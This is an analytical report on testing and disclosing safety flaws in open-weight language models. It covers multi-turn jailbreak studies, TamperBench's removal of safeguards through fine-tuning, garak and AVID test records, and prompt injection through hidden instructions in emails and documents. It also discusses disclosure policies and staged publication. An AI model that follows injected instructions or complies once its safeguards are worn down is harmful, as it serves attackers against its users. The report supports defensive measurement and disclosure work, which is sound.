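It is unclear how many conversations each model had. The study reports 499 "across all models", but 96 aims times five strategies is 480, which is close enough to 499 that this is probably the number for each model. If 499 is the total, each model had only about 62 conversations, and a rate near 50 per cent would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 4 if each model had 499.

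A conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If each message independently had the average 13.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 50 per cent of five-message conversations and about 75 per cent of ten-message ones. The observed average falls between these figures, so extra attempts alone could produce a gap of this size, but they probably don't explain all of it. Mistral Large-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Phi-4 each failed more often than ten independent attempts at their single-prompt rates would produce, which suggests that the conversation itself weakened their refusals.

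Repeating prompts can greatly raise the measured success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) retested 160 prompts for which an earlier study had reported a 31 per cent success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat, with one reply each. They collected 50 replies to each unaltered prompt, at a setting that makes replies more random, and counted a prompt as successful if any reply succeeded. The rate was 83 per cent. The two studies used different judges, but most of the increase probably comes from the extra attempts and the setting.

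For the conversations, Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to write the attacks and score the replies. Chang and colleagues warn that the results may include false positives and negatives. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. It says the testing tool is part of AI Defense, a product it sells, and it recommends that organisations consider "advanced AI security solutions". Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly because the prompts are private.

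The study is good evidence that several of these models, as Cisco ran them, often give in over a long conversation. Rates of 80 or 90 per cent are too high for chance or a mildly inaccurate judge to explain. The study is weaker evidence for how the models rank, or for Cisco's inference that the developers' priorities explain the ranking. Gemma did best in conversation but worse than four of the others on single prompts. It is also very small, and a small model may fail to follow a complicated conversation for reasons unrelated to safety training.

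### Removing safeguards from the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, measured how well the safeguards of 21 open-weight models survive such changes. The team altered each model in nine ways, two of which were ordinary further training on harmless data, which a company might do to adapt a model to its own work.

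For each combination of model and method, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful model. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was. They discarded any configuration that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, by more than 10 per cent. Without that limit, the search can select a model that complies with everything but is no longer very useful. Qwen3-8B's score, for instance, fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

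Under the most effective method, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. This is an average quality score, so it doesn't mean that a model complied with 74 per cent of requests. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. Some of these had weak safeguards to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before anyone altered it.

Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The most resistant version lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before tampering, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models, and no defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

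The University of Waterloo press release *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as among "the most popular" open-weight models. This overstates their popularity, because the list includes five research variants and no model larger than 8 billion parameters. The finding probably extends to larger models, though, since Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in preliminary tests.

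TamperBench is much more clearly about the weights than Cisco's study, because the researchers worked on the models directly. "Vulnerability" is still a poor label for the result. Someone who changes a downloaded model hasn't bypassed any access control, since weights are published in large part so that people can change them. Anyscale made a similar argument about Ray, and it is more convincing here. A patch also wouldn't reach the copies that attackers already have.

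Developers need to consider the result before they release weights, while they can still decide what the model can do. Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless data generally weakened safeguards, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 for harmfulness after such training. An operator that adapts a model should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if the training data was as harmless as customer service transcripts.

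### What the AI Vulnerability Database records

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public collection of failures in AI systems. In AVID's *Database*, its maintainers distinguish a report, which covers one concrete occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a failure that keeps recurring. They sort reports into four types, in increasing order of quantitative evidence:

- An issue is a qualitative finding from one sample or a handful.
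- An advisory is a qualitative finding from several incidents.
- A measurement is a quantitative result with data and a metric.
- A detection is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

The maintainers say the definition of an AI vulnerability "is still evolving" and that they use a working definition. For now they are concentrating on reports and have not yet published any new vulnerability records.

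AVID's 2026 list mixes software flaws with model behaviour. Dozens of entries are copies of CVEs, which AVID files as advisories. One is CVE-2024-12911, a flaw in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data. The flaw allows SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts their own commands into a program's database queries. The list also includes results from garak, a free scanner that sends prompts to a model and checks the replies. Counting AVID's entries therefore won't give the number of vulnerabilities in AI models.

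### Seven passes out of ten

AVID (2026) records a garak test of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, an earlier model from the makers of Kimi K3, in entry AVID-2026-R0153, dated 20 February 2026. Together AI, which runs open-weight models for customers, hosted the model. The model passed 7 of 10 trials on a test for SQL injection. AVID classifies the entry as a measurement.

The test is milder than its name suggests. According to garak's technical reference, it checks whether a model will repeat a database command, which is dangerous only if an application then runs the reply. Repeating a sentence on request is arguably what a model should do. If an application passes a model's replies to a database without checking them, the vulnerability is in the application, and its developers can fix it whichever model they use.

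Ten trials also say little about how often the model fails. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95 per cent Wilson interval, which gives a plausible range for the true rate. With p for the observed pass rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96, the formula is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.7 and n = 10, this gives 0.645 ± 0.248, or about 40 to 89 per cent. The same pass rate over 100 trials would narrow the range to about 60 to 78 per cent.

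The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes ten independent trials. garak's *FAQ* explains that the scanner collects several replies to each prompt because "a single test isn't very informative". The ten trials may therefore cover only one or two different prompts, and more replies to the same prompts wouldn't show how the model handles other prompts.

AVID marks Kimi K2's result yellow for 7 passes out of 10. On the same test and host, it marks OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b green for 8 passes out of 10, and it has the same result for Mistral Small 24B. If the true pass rates were 70 and 80 per cent, a tester would need nearly 300 trials of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

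The reported failure rate depends on the metric too. If a model fails three of ten trials, its failure rate is 30 per cent. But garak can also report whether at least one of several attempts at a prompt made the model fail. If all ten trials used the same prompt, that measure would give 100 per cent for the same replies.

garak's developers don't claim much for these numbers. Their answer to the question of whether the results have scientific validity is "No", and garak's documentation adds that scores from different tests can't be meaningfully compared. The entry is still useful as a record that the behaviour occurred, but it can't support a claim that Kimi K2 is less safe than the other two models.

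### The same weights on another host

AVID's entry names Together AI but doesn't give the system prompt, quantisation or other settings, any of which might have affected the score. Quantisation, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory, can change a model's replies.

There is good evidence that hosting changes how this model behaves. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares how well different hosts handle tool calls, which are a model's requests to use other software. In November 2025, every tool call from Kimi-K2-0905 on Moonshot's own service had the correct format. The share was 72 per cent on Together AI, 76 per cent on a plain installation of vLLM and 73 per cent on a plain installation of SGLang. Several other hosts also reached 100 per cent.

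Moonshot's perfect score also depends on more than the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of one engineer's attempt to reproduce that score, explains that Moonshot's service includes a component that lets the model call only the tools offered in the request. vLLM had no such component at the time. That may explain much of the difference between hosts, even if no one altered the model.

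The engineer's first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's service. The main cause of the shortfall was the chat template. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that the model's code explicitly declared, so it dropped the one that adds a marker opening the model's turn. Without that marker, the model continued the user's text instead of replying to it. Valid calls rose to about 1,000 after Moonshot corrected the template and a related formatting error, without retraining the model.

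These results make it reasonable to suspect that hosting caused the three failures, especially since Moonshot AI found "widespread" differences between its own service and other hosts. They don't show that it did, because they concern tool-call formatting rather than safety, and Together AI may have changed its setup in the three months before AVID's test. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that users need to be able to distinguish defects in a model from errors in how someone runs it.

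### Checks before blaming the weights

The following checks assume that the model had no outside help, such as the downloaded answers that spoiled some of Kimi K3's scores.

1. Repeat the runs. Cisco's researchers left repeated testing of the same single prompts to future work. A failure that happens once in 50 attempts is worth recording, but it is a different finding from one that happens every time. The report should give the number of attempts and say how they were combined.

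2. Use a second judge, and have people read a sample of the replies. Suppose a judge catches every harmful reply but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A measured failure rate of 6.4 per cent, like Phi-4's on single prompts, would then correspond to a true rate of about 1.4 per cent, while Mistral Large-2's 92.8 per cent would hardly change. The errors can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. *When Scanners Lie* (2026), a study of garak, found that reported scores could vary by up to 33 per cent depending on the judge.

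3. Read the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten that an earlier study had used to test for banned political activity. Only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. A model that answers the others hasn't necessarily failed.

4. Record the exact weights and quantisation. "Kimi K2" covers several releases, and a host may be serving a compressed copy. If the failure disappears with the developer's original files at full precision, compression is the likelier cause.

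5. Record the system prompt and the sampling settings, which control how random the replies are. An operator's system prompt can tell a model to ignore its safety training, as some did on exposed Ollama servers. Running the test with and without the prompt separates the operator's choice from the model's own behaviour.

6. Inspect the chat template's output. The tester can compare the final text that reaches the model with the format its developer specifies. An error here can make a model look unsafe or incompetent when it never received a proper question.

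7. Change the host. The tester can send the same prompts to the developer's own service, to another provider and to a local copy. If only one of them produces the failure, its operator probably has something to fix.

A failure that persists through all seven checks is very probably a property of the weights. It should be reported to the model's developer, usually through a channel for model behaviour rather than as a CVE request. AVID-2026-R0153 doesn't contain enough information to carry out most of these checks.

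### An open database under a model's name

Some findings reported under a model's name don't involve the model. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, the security company Wiz looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's public systems. Within minutes it found a database that anyone on the internet could open and take full control of without a password. The database held over a million log entries, including secret keys and users' conversations.

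DeepSeek had misconfigured its own server. It secured the database promptly after Wiz reported the problem, but any secret keys in the logs also needed replacing. The risk was to people who had used DeepSeek's hosted service, and those who ran the weights on their own machines had no patch to install.

Fortune (2025) described the problem accurately, as a failure to secure the database infrastructure. InfoQ (2025) called it a "vulnerability", which could suggest a defect in a product. Crouse (2025), in *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History*, wrote that the discovery highlighted possible risks with "generative AI models", although the same mistake would have exposed an online shop's customers.

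DeepSeek is the name of both the company and its models, so a headline about a "DeepSeek security flaw" could refer to this database or to the 80 per cent of conversations in which Cisco got DeepSeek v3.1 to break its rules. A company that has downloaded the model can ignore the database flaw but may need extra safeguards against the rule-breaking. Wiz drew this distinction, writing that the immediate security risks of AI applications come from "the infrastructure and tools supporting them".

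## Reporting and publishing flaws in released weights

Once a tester has ruled out the prompts, the host and the settings as the cause, the report should go to the model's developer. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but can't withdraw the old one, because anyone who downloaded the weights can keep running them, pass them on or train a new model from them.

Old copies of software survive too, as Ollama's did, but they are easier to replace than old weights. A security patch normally leaves the rest of a program as it was, while new weights can change any reply the model gives. A company that switches to new weights has to repeat its own tests and any fine-tuning (further training on its own data). Some operators will decide this isn't worth the trouble. Others will never hear about the flaw, since developers generally don't know who holds copies.

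### Who wants the flaw fixed

Suppose a company uses a model to sort its email, and the model obeys instructions that an outsider has hidden in a message. The company is the victim and will want the improved version. But if a model explains how to make a weapon when a request has a certain form, someone who wants that explanation will keep the old copy, and no new release can prevent that.

Operators who do upgrade can't assume the flaw is gone. *Security Stress Test* reports that FAR.AI's testers found that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked unchanged on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

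An operator can reduce the danger from a flaw without new weights, for example by filtering messages, removing the model's access to tools or having a person approve its actions. A warning is therefore worth sending even when there is no fix. It has to reach the companies that host the model, those that have fine-tuned it, and those that build products on the fine-tuned versions. A fine-tuned model often has a new name, so its users may not realise that a warning about the original applies to them.

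### What developers accept as a report

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner. They searched bug bounty platforms, the vendors' websites and the standard files in which websites list a security contact. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36 per cent), and only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

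The researchers then recorded which kinds of AI findings those policies accept. To check their method, two of them separately classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely.

| Finding | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Extraction of a secret model | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
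| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27 per cent for jailbreaks represents only three of the 11 policies that mention them. Most vendors don't mention jailbreaks at all, and some of them may accept such reports in practice.

Vendors usually accept reports of extraction and reject reports of jailbreaks, a pattern that is still unhelpful for open-weight models. Extraction is not a flaw when the weights are already public, and Google (2023) excluded it for models that are not confidential. Jailbreaks are among the most common findings about released weights.

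Piao and colleagues quote Google's and OpenAI's reasons for these exclusions. Google says a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and OpenAI says such problems "cannot be fixed directly". OpenAI's argument is fair against paying a bounty for each jailbreak, but it does not justify refusing the information. Google's argument is weaker when a model can send messages or handle other people's data. The researchers found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported incidents they linked to these vendors, but only 5 per cent of vendors accept reports of such problems under their vulnerability policies.

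Policies also differ among the companies that release weights. Meta's bug bounty policy, in a copy from April 2026, covers privacy and security issues in its language models, such as the extraction of training data, and directs other feedback to separate channels. Meta gave researchers more detail about this scope in 2024, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). Someone would have a good case for a bounty after recovering private data from a downloaded Llama model, but probably not after getting it to write abuse.

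Mistral AI takes reports of security vulnerabilities in its products through a disclosure programme and directs reports of general bugs to customer support. It has a separate form, *Report Content*, for content that breaks its terms or the law. People must share a private chat before they can report it, which suggests that Mistral designed the form for its own chat service, and people who run the weights at home have no such chat to share.

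OpenAI has separate forms for reporting security flaws and harmful content, and Piao and colleagues found that its bounty excludes model safety issues. OpenAI has no obvious separate route for reporting flaws in gpt-oss, its open-weight models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI don't appear to publish a policy for model flaws. DeepSeek, in a statement published by CERT/CC, called one reported flaw a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving the model's protections.

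If a developer won't take a report, the finder can try an intermediary. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, covers models from other developers, including open-weight ones such as BLOOM and Llama. It rates the severity of jailbreak reports from low to high, but some listed models have exclusions, such as jailbreaks about illicit substances.

A developer that keeps its weights private can make more use of a jailbreak report than one that releases them. Under Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty program*, accepted researchers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. They get free access to a model protected by the company's current classifiers, which screen for harmful content. If they find a jailbreak, Anthropic can change the classifiers on its servers for all customers. Meta and DeepSeek can't make such a change to copies of their models on other people's machines.

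### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to get one report to everyone who needs it. It builds on a 2025 paper, also led by Shayne Longpre, about how outsiders should disclose flaws in AI systems. Piao and colleagues list three proposals from that paper: a standard report, legal protection for researchers, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. FLARE-AI provides a standard report and an early version of the relay, but legal protection has to come from developers or lawmakers.

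Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases. The forms have 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Most record a model's name but not its version or the service through which the reporter used it. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first. Many researchers didn't know which channels existed.

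The finder of a shared flaw usually has to contact each developer, and Anthropic's *Responsible disclosure policy* makes this an explicit request.

A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the software blocks the report and directs the person to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, it classifies the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. A jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would presumably count as a vulnerability here, although the CVE Program would probably not call it one.

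The form requires six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Optional fields cover contact details, steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files and any plans to publish. The full form has up to 30 fields, but reporters see only those that fit their earlier answers.

The result is a structured file that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI doesn't store it by default, and a reporter can download it without sharing it. Reporters can also choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI sends the file by email or directly into the recipient's system. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI adds that model's developer and the relevant coordinators to the list. It can also convert the report into the formats that CERT/CC and AVID use.

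Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail, so the team compromised by hiding irrelevant fields. Security researchers also used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They had trouble with unclear terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team corrected both.

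Those sessions tested whether people could complete the form. Longpre and colleagues leave the question of whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster action to future research.

Three gaps matter for released weights:

- Flaws that spread through fine-tuning are also left to future work. A reporter can name the original model, but FLARE-AI can't yet trace the models that other people have trained from it.
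- The developers consulted were Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA. The list includes no Chinese developer, although DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai make some of the most widely used open-weight models.
- Sending a report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A developer that regards jailbreaks as outside its policy can ignore a well-structured report as easily as a bad one.

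Hugging Face could help with the first problem. Many model pages name the model the publisher started from, so the platform could show a warning on those pages too. Pages that leave out that information would still not get the warning.

### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tries to bypass a hosted model's safeguards may break the provider's terms of use, and the provider could close the account, sue or go to the police. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow a disclosure policy.

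Meta's promise covers two American laws that worry researchers: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical protections. But Meta decides "in its sole discretion" whether the researcher has complied. The promise also can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose system the researcher touched.

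Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI and 18 per cent of those that don't. Since many vendors have no policy at all, roughly one vendor in five has such a clause.

Released weights reduce some of this risk. A researcher who runs a model on their own computer doesn't enter the developer's systems and has no account to lose. The licence may still restrict what they do. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a third-party analysis, reports that Mistral's usage policy prohibits bypassing safety filters and makes no exception for security research. Whether that policy applies to a downloaded model depends on the model's licence, so a researcher has to read both. Developers could remove the doubt by explicitly allowing researchers to test their released weights in good faith and publish the results.

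### How much to publish

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder withholds the details until users have had time to install a fix. With released weights, that point may never come, and people draw opposite conclusions from this.

Some people would publish everything, including the prompts. Operators who can't expect a patch have to protect themselves, and those who have fine-tuned a model may need to try the attack to find out whether their copy still has the flaw. Companies that make filters need examples too. Full publication lets outsiders check a reported flaw, which they couldn't do with Cisco's private prompts. Secrecy achieves less than it would with a closed model, because an attacker who has the weights can look for the same flaw offline, with no company watching for suspicious requests.

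Others would never publish the working attack, because it would remain usable on every old copy, including by people who lack the skill to find it themselves. Many operators don't need the exact words to disconnect a tool or add a human check. A finder can release more detail later but can't take back what is already public.

The value of withholding a jailbreak prompt depends on whose copy of the model it works against. Someone running the weights on their own machine gains fairly little from the prompt, since they can remove the safeguards by further training, as TamperBench showed. Further training takes more skill than pasting in a prompt, but instructions and altered models are easy to share. The prompt is more dangerous when it works on somebody else's deployment, such as a shop's chatbot with access to customer records, because the attacker can send messages there but can't change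 the weights. However, operators like the shop also have the greatest need for the prompt, to test their own systems.

Researchers who find a flaw can help defenders without equipping attackers by publishing in stages, with a summary for everyone and the full evidence for people who can use it to make repairs. Schwarz (2025) did this in *Unvalidated Trust* after testing how four models handle untrusted text. Two were open-weight: a DeepSeek model, which he used through the company's service, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which he ran on his own machine.

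| | Public set | Restricted set |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Test method, edited prompts, scoring rules, summary results and notes on what he removed | Full transcripts and the information linking them to each provider |
| Recipients | Anyone | Affected providers and, in confidence, peer reviewers |

In the public examples, Schwarz replaced commands, file locations and similar details with placeholders but kept the order of the steps. Readers can therefore follow how a weakness works, though a skilled attacker might work out some of the missing details.

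He also offers recipients of the restricted set a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the archive. If anyone altered the archive, the code would no longer match. Two recipients can therefore confirm they have the same evidence, although a matching code doesn't prove the evidence is correct. Publishing the code would commit him publicly to the original archive without revealing its contents.

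Schwarz's arrangement fits hosted models better than released weights. He says he contacted the affected providers, and they can request the full transcripts. He describes no way for a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers to request them. He also gives no dates for his reports to the providers and includes no replies from them. The paper is dated 3 November 2025, less than eight weeks after the tests ended, so readers can't judge whether the providers had a reasonable chance to respond.

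Sharing the evidence with more operators would help them but increase the risk of a leak. If each recipient had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with five recipients and about 64 per cent with 50. A finder could keep the group small by starting with the developer, the largest hosts and a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Those organisations could then test copies for smaller operators without handing over the attack.

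Staged publication is probably the best default. Full publication makes more sense when the attack is already circulating, as with the DeepSeek jailbreak, because defenders may be the only people who haven't seen it. Some material should stay private permanently, such as working weapon instructions generated by a model, since operators don't need them to fix anything.

The finder should set a date for reviewing the secrecy, since there may be no patch to end it. If the developer doesn't reply, the finder can still publish the summary, as CERT Polska did for Ollama's updater. When several developers share a flaw, they all need warning before the details are published, as the copies of vLLM's code showed. Weights are easiest to repair before release, and a delay like Z.ai's two weeks lets outside testers report problems while the developer still controls every copy.

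### What a sound report states

An operator should be able to tell from a public report whether the finding applies to their deployment and what to do about it. The example below is invented.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected object and version | The weights of Example-8B, release 2, from the developer's own page. Release 1 has the same flaw. Nobody has tested fine-tuned versions. |
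| Setup | Original precision, a named version of vLLM, the developer's chat template and no system prompt. Five attempts with each of 40 prompts, at a stated randomness setting. Two people checked the results. |
| Type of finding | Model behaviour. The model followed instructions hidden in a document in 62 of 200 attempts (31 per cent). The finder knows of no software defect and has not requested a CVE. |
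| Recipients and dates | The developer on 3 March, and two hosts and CERT/CC on 10 March. The developer confirmed the result on 20 March. One host has not replied. |
| Details held back | The exact hidden text, because it works on deployments that have no fix. Operators can ask CERT/CC to test their copy. The finder will review this on 1 September. |
| Advice to users | Don't let the model send email without a person's approval. Release 3 failed in 4 of 200 attempts under the same conditions, so keep the approval step after upgrading. |

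A report should identify the affected object carefully because a model and a product built on it can share a name. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, separate tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it, and a report should do the same. A finder who tested only a hosted service should name that service and leave open whether the weights are at fault. For downloaded weights, a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) identifies the copy more reliably than its name.

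The setup should list the settings that can change a result, such as the system prompt. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives differences in such settings as one reason model findings are hard to reproduce. When OpenAI reports flaws to other organisations, it typically includes the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the result and, where feasible, a ready-made test environment. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* also provides for an engineer to review each report before it goes out. A finder who withholds the prompts can still publish the other settings and the number of attempts.

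The report should also name the measure. A 10 March entry in AVID (2026) covers Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 on Together AI. The model passed all 256 trials when scored by a detector for toxic comments, but only 164 when scored by a detector for particular trigger words. An operator would also need to know what the test was meant to detect and whether the failure matters in their application.

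Dates in the report let readers see whether the developer had time to respond, and they help other finders avoid sending duplicates. The report should also say if a recipient did not reply, without guessing why.

The advice should start with something an operator can do immediately. "Upgrade to the latest version" is useful only if the finder has tested that version, and people running a fine-tuned model may have no upgrade to install. They can still limit which files, tools and accounts the model can reach.
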